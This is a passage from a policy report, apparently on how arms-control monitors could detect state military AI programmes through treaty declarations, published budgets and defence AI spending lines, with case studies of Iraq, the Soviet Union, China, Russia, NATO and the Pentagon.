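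After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it in April 1991 to declare its nuclear facilities and admit inspectors to any of them. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. An Iraqi engineer then defected and described the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and American satellites tracked the equipment as the Iraqis moved it between sites. In late June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, and in September inspectors seized documents that described the weapons project in detail.

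### Did the money ever give a programme away?

In two of these episodes, the Phoebus scandal and the Atlanta loans, financial evidence emerged before outsiders understood the weapons programme, and people inside the business helped to reveal it. The film company's missing report made Wenkel suspicious, but he needed a former director to tell him who was behind the loans. The Atlanta branch left the lending out of its official books, so an analyst who had only those books would have missed it.

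In both cases the payments also had a more familiar explanation than a weapons programme. A navy that props up a film company looks corrupt or politically partisan, and a bank branch with secret loans looks fraudulent. Newspapers and prosecutors pursued those explanations, which were partly correct, and did not ask which weapons the money might have paid for. An arms-control monitor with the same documents would at least have had a reason to ask. The intermediary's name would have been the most useful detail for such a monitor. The Berliner Bankverein connected the submarine, aircraft, speedboat and bacon ventures, so one set of ledgers could have led to nearly all the projects.

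Other evidence revealed the purpose of the work. Pasechnik could say what the institutes were for, the Iraqi engineer could say what the magnets were for, and the inspectors at Fallujah could photograph the equipment. For the example programme, Pasechnik's counterpart would be an engineer who had labelled the training images and knew they showed tanks.

These cases are a poor guide to how often each method succeeds, because the historical record contains only programmes that somebody found. Suppose there were 40 hidden programmes, 10 careless about money and 30 careful, and that outsiders had a 60 per cent chance of exposing each careless programme and a 10 per cent chance of exposing each careful one. On average, they would find six careless programmes and three careful ones. A historian studying only those nine would conclude that two-thirds of hidden programmes are careless, when the true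 share is a quarter.

The bias is probably against programmes in stable, undefeated states, which are less likely to appear in the record at all. Captured archives are a main source for Germany, inspectors had exceptional powers in Iraq because it had lost a war, and the Soviet programme became public as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Intelligence services may also have detected some programmes from bank records and kept quiet to protect their sources, in which case the public record would understate how useful financial evidence is for detection.

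### Declarations triggered by state funding

The discovery in Iraq changed the rules for nuclear inspections. Until then, according to the IAEA, the system had focused mainly on nuclear material and activities that states declared. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can conclude with the agency. One clause makes state funding a reason to declare research, which is unusual in arms control.

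Article 2.a.(i), as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires a state to provide "a general description of and information specifying the location of" research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle. It applies to research "not involving nuclear material", which the older agreements hardly covered. The duty applies wherever the research takes place, as long as it is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. A grant from a civilian ministry or state control of the organisation doing the work therefore creates the same duty as a defence ministry's contract.

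The first draft was broader and covered all such research the state knew about, whoever paid for it. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how the draft narrowed. Germany objected that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and financed nuclear research, often without having to register it. Japan said governments usually could not obtain such information from private firms or guarantee its accuracy. Some states wanted to make the duty subject to their national laws. The agency's staff replied that a state could then neutralise the protocol by passing a law.

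The compromise split the duty according to the state's involvement. A government must declare research it is connected with. For purely private research it need only "make every reasonable effort", and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste. Mexico warned that this wording might create loopholes, while the chairman of the talks insisted it implied a very serious effort. Rosenthal and colleagues record that the chairman also agreed with Britain that the clause on state research covers everything linked to the state in any way. That reading is broader than the words require, since the final text has "specifically authorized" where the chairman's earlier draft had only "authorized".

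The definition of research excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and medical and agricultural applications, among other things. The state must make its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. It must also declare its general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle, including planned research, once the authorities have approved them.

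The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check all this information. It can ask for access to a research location away from a declared nuclear site to resolve a question or inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records. The list of permitted activities does not include examining bank statements or grant accounts. State funding determines what a government has to declare, but inspectors mostly test the declaration by physical means.

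South Korea had repeatedly told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its research on enriching uranium with lasers did not involve nuclear material, and it would not allow sampling until it had submitted its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. In that declaration, on 23 August 2004, it admitted to three enrichment experiments in January and February 2000, according to the IAEA's (2004) report to its board. The IAEA (2004) announced at the time that the quantities were only milligrams and that South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

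The state institute responsible had worried that the protocol would make the experiments difficult to keep secret, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The institute admitted them to the science ministry in June 2004, two months before the declaration. The duty to declare seems to have worked largely because a false statement was risky. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a model trained on borrowed chips leaves no comparable trace once the firm has deleted its files. The case also shows that a government can make a declaration in good faith and still be wrong about its own laboratories.

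By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. Iran is among the 12 that have signed it but not brought it into force. In 138 of the 144, the IAEA also has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of these 138 states in 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual findings. In the other 63, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. The number of fully cleared states was also 75 in 2024. Even though the agency can measure uranium, it can give a complete assurance for only slightly more than half of the states that accept the stronger rules.

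### The biological weapons forms

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information since 1987 through forms called confidence-building measures, which they extended in 1991. These forms cover funding in more detail than the nuclear protocol does. A government with a biological defence programme is supposed to report the programme's total funding and where it comes from. It should also state whether companies, universities or other non-defence facilities do part of the work under contract, and what share of the money they receive. For individual facilities, it should indicate whether the defence ministry finances the work wholly or in part.

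A monitor of military AI would want to ask similar questions. However, nobody verifies the answers, and for most of the forms' history, fewer than half of the parties have submitted them in any given year, although the parties have agreed that all of them should.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention from the first exchange, while Biopreparat was developing weapons, but they did not reveal the programme. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in 1992, on a new form covering past activities, more than two years after the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Questions about funding will likewise mainly reveal programmes that a government is willing to describe. They can still be useful when a government is unwilling, because a specific false figure is easier to challenge than silence, provided that someone has other evidence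 to compare it with.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

A declaration also needs a definition of what a state has to declare. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles dual-use materials by defining weapons by their purpose. It counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A state cannot rely on merely claiming a harmless purpose, because the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks can therefore lawfully hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

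The convention also has lists of chemicals that determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the ban does not depend on them. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not listed. It was still a chemical weapon under the convention because they used it to poison people. The parties added agents of this type to the lists the following year. AI changes faster than chemistry, so a definition that covers things nobody has yet thought to list would be valuable.

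The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger record on what states have declared than on what they have left out. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. But after Syria declared its stockpile in 2013, inspectors found evidence of chemicals and activities missing from the declaration. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

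Quantity is useful evidence for chemicals because a large stock is costly to make and hard to explain. It would be less useful for AI because a firm can copy a trained model any number of times for almost nothing. Most of the evidence would have to come from the type of model. For example, a model for surveying crops would not need to distinguish between two kinds of tank, so that ability would suggest a military use.

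The other difficulty is deciding which purposes to prohibit. The chemical convention permits some military uses of toxic chemicals, such as rocket fuel, because they do not depend on poisoning anyone. Armies use image recognition to find targets, but also to find damaged runways and lost soldiers. Unless an agreement banned all military AI, it would have to specify which of these uses it prohibited, and one model might serve several of these uses.

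### What the example programme would have to declare

No AI agreement has such clauses, but the three treaties suggest what one could require. The entries below assume that the state tells the truth.

| Treaty used as a model | Entry for the example programme | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protocol: state-linked research and its location | A recognition model for aerial images, trained by a state-owned firm at a city-subsidised computing centre | Whether the developers could call the work basic research |
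| Biological forms: funding and its sources | $20 million grant; $100 million loan at 2 per cent; 480,000 free chip-hours; nothing from the defence ministry | How much of the loan paid for port cameras |
| Chemical convention: purpose, with consistent types and quantities | Intended users, kinds of object in the training images, places of testing | Whether the army would later use the model for something prohibited |

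The grant alone would bring the project under a rule like Article 2.a.(i), and so would the state's control of the firm. It would be less clear whether the rule covered a private company doing the same work without the grant. A general loan from a state bank is not obviously funding for a particular project, and a government might argue that a city's free chips are not state support. To close these gaps, negotiators would have to list loans, guarantees, equity, tax relief and computing time in the text, and specify that support from cities and state banks counts. The chairman's informal understanding about links to the state would be a weak basis for an accusation.

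If a broad rule covered every image-recognition project with any public support, however, a large country might have to declare thousands, and the project that mattered would be hard to find among them. The nuclear negotiators had a natural limit in the fuel cycle, a short list of industrial steps that a state needs to make bomb material. For AI, negotiators might limit the duty to projects that use more than a certain amount of computation, or to firms that also supply the armed forces. The second limit would cover the example firm but not a new company with no military customers.

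Like the firm's annual accounts, the declaration could arrive too late. Under the nuclear protocol's timetable, a state would not have to report a project that began in January 2027 until 15 May 2028. A 40-day training run that started on 1 January 2027 would have ended 15 months earlier. The duty to declare approved plans would give earlier warning, but only if the plans were detailed enough to include a $20 million research grant.

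## Published budgets: estimating military spending under civilian headings

Two rivals could agree to spend no more than a fixed sum on their armed forces, with each free to choose its own weapons. They would then not have to define military AI or any other weapon, or decide whether a recognition model counted as one. Diplomats discussed such limits for much of the twentieth century, but the great powers never agreed on one. Each would have needed to know the others' actual military spending, including any under civilian headings. Economists have developed ways to estimate this from outside, and their results show how much a monitor can learn from a published budget.

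### Spending limits as arms control

Members of the League of Nations agreed in its covenant to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments and about industries adaptable to war. From 1924 the League's secretariat published a yearbook on members' forces, defence budgets and economic capacity for war. Sixty states reported their defence spending between 1925 and 1931, according to a history of such reporting by the United Nations (2010), written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The yearbook would not have revealed Captain Lohmann's submarines, because most of his money never passed through the defence budget.

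In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to poorer countries. A percentage cut does not require states to agree on a fair level of spending, but its effect depends on what each state chooses to call military. A state that lists 100 units of military spending, 10 of them for research, could meet the target by moving the research to its science ministry's budget without changing what its laboratories do.

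No cut followed, but the proposal led the UN General Assembly to start work on a common form for reporting military spending. Experts designed the form in 1976 as a grid. Its columns are parts of the armed forces, such as land, naval and air forces, and its rows are kinds of spending: operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development. Fourteen states with different budget systems tested it, and a panel adjusted it based on their answers. Since 1981 the UN has asked every member to fill it in each year.

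At first governments saw the form as preparation for cuts in military budgets. In 1981 and 1982 a further group of experts studied how to compare prices between countries and how to verify an agreement. This was the first detailed study of these questions by a UN group, according to the UN disarmament office's *Reduction of Military Budgets* (UNODA, 1983). The group recognised that a verification system might be necessary. Western governments would not negotiate without open and comparable figures, a condition the Soviet Union and its allies opposed. By the time the two sides settled the principles for an agreement in 1989, the Cold War was ending and interest in cutting budgets by treaty had faded.

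The General Assembly then kept the form but changed its purpose. The Assembly's resolutions on the subject had once referred to reducing military spending, but by 1994 they came under the heading "objective information on military matters". Reporting had become a confidence-building measure, like the exchange of forms between parties to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Participation has been patchy. An average of 23 states a year reported in the 1980s, 32 in the 1990s and 74 between 2001 and 2009, and about one in eight of the 2001–2009 reports only confirmed that the state had no military spending. About 120 states were publishing some figures elsewhere at the time, so many that did not report to the UN were not keeping their totals secret. Governments can now choose a form that requires only one figure. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* describes a workshop that the UN and SIPRI held in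 April 2026 to teach officials how to fill in the forms from budgets they had already published. China joined in 2007, but the UN has Chinese reports for only eight of the 19 financial years from 2006 to 2024, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by CSIS, a Washington research centre.

Even a government that reports conscientiously could omit the example programme. The United Nations history lists several reasons why reported figures may be incomplete. One is that a government may pay for military research from a general science budget without stating the military share.

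### Why satellites could not check a budget

The Soviet proposals never got far with Western governments because they contained no means of comparing budgets or checking compliance. Becker (1977), in *Soviet proposals for international reduction of military budgets*, argued that the objection was serious and not a pretext. Abraham Becker was an economist at RAND, an American research institute, and had served on the UN's expert group. Parties to the missile treaties of the 1970s relied on national technical means, such as satellites, to monitor each other from outside their territory. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to see how a government spends its money. A limit on spending therefore requires at least as much information as a limit on weapons, and the other government has to supply nearly all of it.

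Becker still saw advantages in spending limits. In his testimony to Congress, *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure* (Becker, 1977), he pointed out that the first agreements on strategic missiles had not reduced what either side spent on its strategic forces. A limit on one weapon leaves a state free to put the money into another. He supported the UN's reporting form as a small step, but listed four problems with going further: defining and measuring military spending, working out how limits would affect each side's security, verifying the limits, and Soviet secrecy.

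The published Soviet budget had a single line for defence, which in the 1970s stood at about 17 billion roubles a year. American analysts did not believe this figure, so the CIA counted Soviet divisions, ships and aircraft, estimated what each would cost to buy and run, and converted the result into roubles. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Its count of tanks and missiles was largely unchanged. Most of the increase came from new evidence about prices, which implied that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than analysts had thought.

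The revision showed that an estimate of spending could change greatly while the evidence about weapons stayed the same. It did more to make the Soviet Union look poorer than to make it look stronger. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev confirmed that the official budget line had been incomplete when he announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion published before.

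Errors of this size would have made a 10 per cent cut hard to verify. If a state spends 100 and a monitor's estimate may be wrong by 15 per cent either way, the estimate could be anywhere from 85 to 115 before the cut and from 76.5 to 103.5 after it, so a figure of 95 would fit either case. An error that stays the same every year is much less of a problem, because an estimate that is always 15 per cent too high would fall from 115 to 103.5 and still show the 10 per cent cut. But if the state moves spending to headings the monitor does not count, the error changes, and the estimate will show a cut even though total spending has not fallen.

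### China: a total built item by item

SIPRI tries to count military spending wherever it appears in a government's accounts. Its definition covers the armed forces and the defence ministry, military research, soldiers' pensions, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. Tian and Su (2021) applied this definition to China in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*. They started from the official defence budget for 2019, 1,213 billion yuan, and looked for military items outside it.

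| Item outside the defence budget | Billion yuan, 2019 | How Tian and Su obtained the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and testing | 172.6 | Science spending by agencies that publish no accounts, with 90 per cent assumed to be military |
| Payments to demobilised and retired soldiers | 139.9 | Published lines in civilian budgets |
| People's Armed Police | 123.6 | Published central and local budgets |
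| Coast guard | 11.1 | Half of an outside estimate of its cost, scaled up as the fleet grew |
| Arms imports | 0.5 | An older estimate that SIPRI was phasing out |
| Military construction | 0.1 | A published line in the finance ministry's budget documents |

These items add 448 billion yuan to the official budget, bringing SIPRI's total to 1,660 billion yuan, or about $240 billion. Nearly three-fifths of the addition is spending that the Chinese government publishes under civilian headings, so the main question about that part is whether it should count as military.

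The last row of the table goes back to the 1990s, when the scholar Shaoguang Wang estimated from data for 1949 to 1979 that about 5 per cent of China's spending on capital construction was military. The government stopped publishing the construction totals after 2006, so SIPRI raised its last estimate each year in line with economic growth, reaching 69.4 billion yuan for 2019. Tian and Su then found budget documents that separated military from civilian construction and listed 96 million yuan for the military in 2019. If the published line is complete, the old estimate was about 700 times too high.

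China has built runways, hangars and radar stations on islands in the South China Sea, but Tian and Su could not find where the government recorded the cost. One possibility was a budget line for infrastructure in "frontier and minority areas", worth 33 billion yuan in 2019, but the documents do not separate any spending on the islands from spending on ordinary roads. Tian and Su concluded that their construction figure was probably too low by between a few hundred million and a few billion yuan. Even so, the true figure would be far below 69 billion.

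The treatment of arms imports was weak for a different reason. Wang assumed that China paid for foreign weapons from a special account outside the defence budget. This was plausible in the early 1990s, when China was signing contracts with Russia that looked too large for its published equipment budget. Later studies repeated the claim, but when Tian and Su followed the references, almost all of them led back to Wang or took the point for granted. A monitor who counted these studies as separate evidence would make the same mistake as one who counts a firm's state ownership three times.

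In total, the revision, which drew on better information about past spending, lowered SIPRI's estimate for 2019 by about 143 billion yuan, or 8 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in China's official budget that year, the size of cut proposed in 1973, would have been smaller, at 121 billion yuan.

Military research is the largest addition and the one closest to AI. For 2011 to 2014, researchers subtracted the spending that civilian agencies published from the central government's science budget and assumed that the remainder went to agencies with military or security work. SIPRI counts 90 per cent of that remainder as military. For later years, it extends the series using the growth rate of the whole central science budget. No document gives the 90 per cent figure. If the true share were 70 per cent, the research item would fall from 172.6 billion to about 134 billion yuan, a difference of more than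 $5 billion.

The method also treats secrecy as a sign of military purpose. It counts an agency that publishes its accounts as civilian, even if some of its grants help the army, and a secretive agency as mostly military. This is sensible for estimating a national total, but it works badly for dual-use research, which a government can fund openly.

By 2018 local governments accounted for more than three-fifths of China's public spending on science and technology. Tian and Su left local military research out of their total because they had no way to separate it from civilian research. They suggest that about 3.5 billion yuan might be missing as a result, an estimate based on the local share of the ordinary defence budget, about 2 per cent. They also left out subsidies to arms companies, which serve civilian customers too.

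### How much of the gap is definition, and how much is price?

China's official defence budget for 2025 was about $246 billion. SIPRI (2026) estimated actual military spending at about $336 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated it at $341 billion. SIPRI's figure is 36 per cent above the official one, about the same gap as Tian and Su found for the 2010s. The similarity is only weak evidence that the true gap has been steady, because a method that extrapolates some items from growth rates tends to produce a stable ratio.

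Outside estimates of China's military spending have come closer to the official budget over the longer term. According to CSIS, the American defence department thought in 2002 that China might be spending more than four times what it announced. By 2025 the department estimated that spending was 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget. CSIS suggests that the official figures may now be more accurate than before. The budget also includes some costs that other countries would treat as civilian, such as disaster relief, for which other agencies are supposed to reimburse the army.

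Other estimates are much higher. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, notes that the US Senate has heard a figure of $700 billion. A more careful 2024 study by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel and two colleagues estimated that year's spending at about $471 billion. Most of the gap between this and the official budget comes from adjusting for purchasing power, which means estimating what China's soldiers, services and equipment would cost at American prices, and not from hidden money. For example, a software engineer at a Chinese arms firm might earn the equivalent of $30,000 a year, while an American with the same skills earns $90,000. An estimate at market exchange rates counts $30,000 for the Chinese engineer, and one adjusted for purchasing power counts $90,000, although nobody has paid the other $60,000.

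CSIS reports that the $471 billion is about 1.4 times the value at market exchange rates, which implies a market value of about $336 billion for 2024 (coincidentally the same as SIPRI's figure for 2025). The official 2024 budget was worth about $235 billion. So of the $236 billion between the lowest and highest figures, roughly $101 billion comes from a wider definition of military spending and $135 billion from adjusting for price differences.

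The right figure depends on what a monitor wants to know. Purchasing-power figures are better for comparing how many engineers two armies can employ, which could matter a great deal for AI, where salaries are a large cost. They are less suitable for chips bought abroad, which cost roughly the same in any currency. They do not help find undeclared programmes, because the conversion only raises the value of spending the analyst already knows about.

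### Russia: subtraction and its limits

The secret share of Russia's federal spending rose from 15.1 per cent in 2021, the year before Russia invaded Ukraine, to 28.6 per cent in 2025, according to a budget review by Moscow's Gaidar Institute reported by The Moscow Times (2026). The finance ministry still publishes total spending under each main heading, called a chapter, so analysts can estimate the secret amount by subtracting the disclosed lines within a chapter from its total.

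*A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026), a study for SIPRI, reports that the "National defence" chapter came to 13.57 trillion roubles in the amended budget for 2025. Open lines accounted for 2.88 trillion, so 10.69 trillion, or 79 per cent, had no stated purpose. This money is secret but on-budget, so the chapter total already includes it.

Cooper then looked for military items in other budget chapters. He found another 2.39 trillion roubles, including 604 billion for social support and 557 billion for military pensions. The defence ministry spent 137 billion on health, and the National Guard, a paramilitary force, cost about 393 billion. These items brought total military spending to almost 16 trillion roubles, about 18 per cent above the defence chapter. The total leaves out regional governments, which spent roughly another trillion roubles on bonuses for new recruits and compensation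 for the wounded and the families of the dead.

Military spending under civilian headings can move in the opposite direction to the defence chapter. In the budget law for 2026, the defence chapter fell by 1.45 trillion roubles from the year before, while military spending elsewhere rose by 376 billion, offsetting about a quarter of the cut. Much of the increase came in a secret part of "Social policy", which grew from 242 billion to 594 billion roubles. Cooper regards this money as clearly military, although the government has not said what it is for.

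His total has some independent support. Russia's defence minister said in December 2025 that his ministry's spending that year was 7.3 per cent of national output. Cooper's estimate is 7.5 per cent, or 7.2 per cent without the National Guard and the border service, which the ministry does not run.

### The German estimate

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, has published much higher figures. Anews' *German intelligence agency* (2026) reports that the BND said in February 2026 it had added items Russia records outside its defence budget, such as the defence ministry's construction projects, military IT programmes and social benefits for soldiers. The BND's best-known claim, that true Russian spending was 66 per cent above the official figure, applies to 2022 and 2023, not 2025, according to The Straits Times' *German intelligence says Russian military spending far higher than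 reported*. The pairs of figures below, in billions of euros, come from press accounts of the BND's analysis.

| Period | Official | BND | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 106 | 66% |
| 2023 | 82 | 136 | 66% |
| 2024 | 140 | 202 | 44% |
| January to September 2025 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| All of 2025, partly projected | 150 | 250 | 67% |

The two entries for 2025 are hard to reconcile. The full-year pair comes from the Bulgarian newspaper *Trud*. If both entries were right, official spending would have fallen to €32 billion in the last quarter, from an average of €39 billion in each of the first three, while the BND's figure rose sharply to €87 billion. Russia tends to spend heavily at the end of the year, which should raise both figures. The two official amounts most likely cover different things. The total is also uncertain, since Anews' *Russia's hidden military spending far above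 official figures* (2026) gives €245 billion for the year and says the fourth quarter was a projection.

The German total is about $290 billion, or 10 per cent of Russia's output. SIPRI's is $190 billion, or 7.5 per cent. The BND says that NATO's definition of defence spending is broader than Russia's, which explains why its total exceeds the official figure. But SIPRI's definition is also broad, and covers pensions and construction too, so the $100 billion difference needs another explanation. The BND may have intelligence that Cooper lacks, or it may have counted war costs that he leaves out. As reported, it named the kinds of item it had added but gave no sum for each. Cooper's total is better evidence for an outsider, because anyone with the budget documents can check it line by line.

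Military IT programmes are the item in the German list closest to AI. A target-recognition model might well belong under that heading, along with payroll software and office computers.

### What secrecy leaves visible

Researchers in other countries have reached similar conclusions about the Russian figures. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, found before the 2022 invasion that nearly 70 per cent of the items in the defence budget were secret. It still judged that the sources gave a relatively good picture of how much Russia spent on defence each year, but only a limited breakdown by service or type of activity. Janis Kluge, an economist at SWP, a research institute in Berlin, came to the same view about the wartime budgets in *An update on Russian military spending*. He subtracts open from total spending across the whole budget and treats about 80 per cent of the secret remainder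 as military. This lets him track total military spending, but not exactly what the government buys with it.

The method can reveal a change in spending within months. By Cooper's count, Russia had planned to cut military spending to 14.9 trillion roubles in 2026. In *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans*, Kluge (2026) calculated that it spent 10.7 trillion in the first half of the year, 30 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026) reported that by September the government was planning to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence in 2027, up from 13.5 trillion in its earlier plan.

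Accounting can distort the apparent timing of spending, though. Kluge, in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*, found that secret spending was 43 per cent higher in the first quarter than a year before. But according to The Public's *Russia's military spending on the war against Ukraine has reached a record*, he also suspected that the finance ministry had moved some payments from December into the new year to keep the 2025 deficit on target. Secret spending had been unusually low at the end of 2025. A monitor comparing single quarters could mistake such a delay for a build-up.

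The budget's classification codes reveal some information about its secret part. The finance ministry publishes instructions that describe the general category behind each code, even where the budget law conceals the amount. *Defence expenditures, secrecy and state programmes in the Russian federal budget*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI), uses a data-driven method to follow these categories across the budget and over time. An analyst can use this method to learn what kinds of activity the government funds in secret, though a category is much broader than a project.

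### When governments want spending to look military

Russia has reasons to make its military spending look smaller, while NATO members now have reasons to make theirs look larger because they agreed in June 2025 to raise it to 5 per cent of national output by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent must go to core military spending, but up to 1.5 per cent can be "defence- and security-related", which may include protecting infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies or strengthening the arms industry.

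For an economy with an output of $2 trillion, the looser category amounts to $30 billion a year. SIPRI criticises NATO for giving little guidance on the category's limits, and warns that governments may relabel civilian projects to meet the target. In 2025 Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily towards the target. The core figures are not fully transparent either. NATO's estimate of Canada's military spending in 2025 was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and NATO did not disclose what the extra money was for.

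Money from other ministries can also be a legitimate part of the total. The German defence ministry's *Deutschland investiert in Verteidigung und stärkt das Bündnis* explains that the country's figure for NATO includes welfare for soldiers and necessary military building work paid for from other parts of the federal budget. But Germany now also has a domestic reason to classify spending as military. Since 2025, military spending above 1 per cent of national output has been exempt from the country's constitutional limit on borrowing, so a minister may find money for a project more easily if it counts as defence.

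A NATO member could plausibly count a subsidised computing centre for local industry under the 1.5 per cent category, even if no soldier used it. A monitor who searched for AI projects with a defence label would find the computing centre but miss a recognition model that a science ministry had funded elsewhere. The label is better evidence of what the government gains from the classification than of what the project does.

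### One programme inside a national total

The example programme would barely show up in any of these estimates. In a country with China's budget arrangements, SIPRI's method would count none of the $36 million in state support if the science ministry published its spending. The $20 million grant would be treated as civilian, and the free computing time would fall under local science spending, which Tian and Su exclude. The $100 million loan would also be left out because a bank loan is not government spending.

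If the ministry stopped publishing its accounts, the method would count 90 per cent of the grant as military, but it would also count 90 per cent of everything else the ministry funded, from crop surveys to cancer research. The grant would also be too small to affect the result. Changing the assumed military share by one percentage point changes the research item by about 1.9 billion yuan, or nearly $280 million, which is 14 times the grant.

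A programme would have to be very large to stand out in budget estimates. SIPRI's and the London institute's estimates of China's spending in 2025 are unusually close, but they differ by more than $5 billion, enough to fund about 150 programmes the size of the example. Budget estimates are better suited to detecting a general build-up, such as Russia's in 2026, when spending departed from the plan by trillions of roubles.

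The same evidence can at least suggest where to look, such as an agency that stops publishing its accounts or a civilian chapter in which a secret line appears. In Russia's budget for 2025, the open line for applied defence research was only 25 billion roubles (about $300 million), less than 0.2 per cent of the defence chapter. Russia is fighting a large war with drones and almost certainly spends more than that on military research, so most of the work must be funded from the secret part of the chapter or under other headings. A monitor would need records that name the recipients to find out which firms are doing it.

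## AI spending disclosures: what they show and leave out

A monitor can search more narrowly with figures for AI spending than with national military totals. Governments publish AI lines in defence budgets, accounts of AI research across agencies, and statistics that sort public research by purpose. Companies report their spending on data centres and other capital projects. The United States publishes more of this information than any other large military power, so its figures show roughly the most a monitor can expect to learn from such disclosures today.

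### The Pentagon's AI lines

The Pentagon's request for the 2026 financial year was the first to give autonomy its own total, $13.4 billion. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists this sum under "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which also covers drones that a person steers by radio, although people often cite it as a budget for AI and autonomy. The overview discusses AI in a separate paragraph, which gives no sum. That paragraph describes AI as a capability that will be part of every system, which makes it hard to price separately. For example, the cost of AI in a fighter's radar may be included in the fighter's budget line.

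Other AI money in the request was scattered across the department. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* lists $486 million for basic AI research in the Army, $147 million for "tactical autonomy" in the Air Force, and $582 million for Alpha-1, a department-wide effort that offers services such as data labelling. The Navy's largest autonomy programme, the MQ-25 refuelling drone, had no budget line of its own, partly because the Navy had spread the drone's components across other programmes.

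The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, did publish an AI total for 2027. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts it at $58.5 billion, including the networks that link sensors and commanders across the services. The four items it names add up to $57.3 billion, leaving $1.2 billion undescribed. By far the largest item is $46 billion for computing infrastructure. The line-by-line list in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows where in the budget that $46 billion and two smaller AI requests would go.

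| Purpose | Title of the budget line | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | Major Equipment, OSD (the defence secretary's office) | 29.5 |
| AI infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency (operating costs) | 12.3 |
| AI infrastructure | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | 4.2 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", details classified | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | 2.4 |
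| AI "pace setting projects" | Alpha-1 Development Activities | 0.5 |

Searching the titles for "artificial intelligence" would find $4.2 billion out of $48.9 billion, or about 9 per cent. The department's own list connects each line to its purpose, so it is not hiding the rest. But a government that published only the titles would reveal very little.

The line for the secretary's office also includes $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in dual-use technologies, including AI hardware. The department plans to request money for the fund only once. The fund's returns and the proceeds from a programme to make money from assets would then pay for later investments, without new defence appropriations. The fund's spending would start on-budget but could become much harder to follow within a year or two.

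The name of the main initiative, "AI Arsenal", is ambiguous. The department's overview uses it for the whole $46 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives the Arsenal $29.5 billion, the amount in the secretary's line. The study leaves out operating costs, which explains $12.3 billion of the difference, but it also omits the $4.2 billion line that has AI in its title. DefenseScoop, a news site, likewise reports a request of close to $30 billion, for secure data centres and AI supercomputers that the whole military would share.

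The Pentagon asked Congress to fund the Arsenal, its biggest AI request, through a reconciliation bill, a special budget procedure outside the annual spending bills. By 3 September 2026, Congress had approved no money for it. When Congress last used this procedure for defence, in 2025, it granted some of the money for broad purposes and did not publish the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress funds the Arsenal this way, the spending may be hard for outsiders to trace.

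### When a new label looks like new spending

The budget line named Sovereign AI Infrastructure rises from zero in 2025 and 2026 to a requested $4.2 billion the following year, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The US defence department justifies the request by saying that it currently buys disconnected clusters of AI chips as the need arises. It was therefore already spending money on such chips under other titles, and the line shows zero for earlier years only because its title is new.

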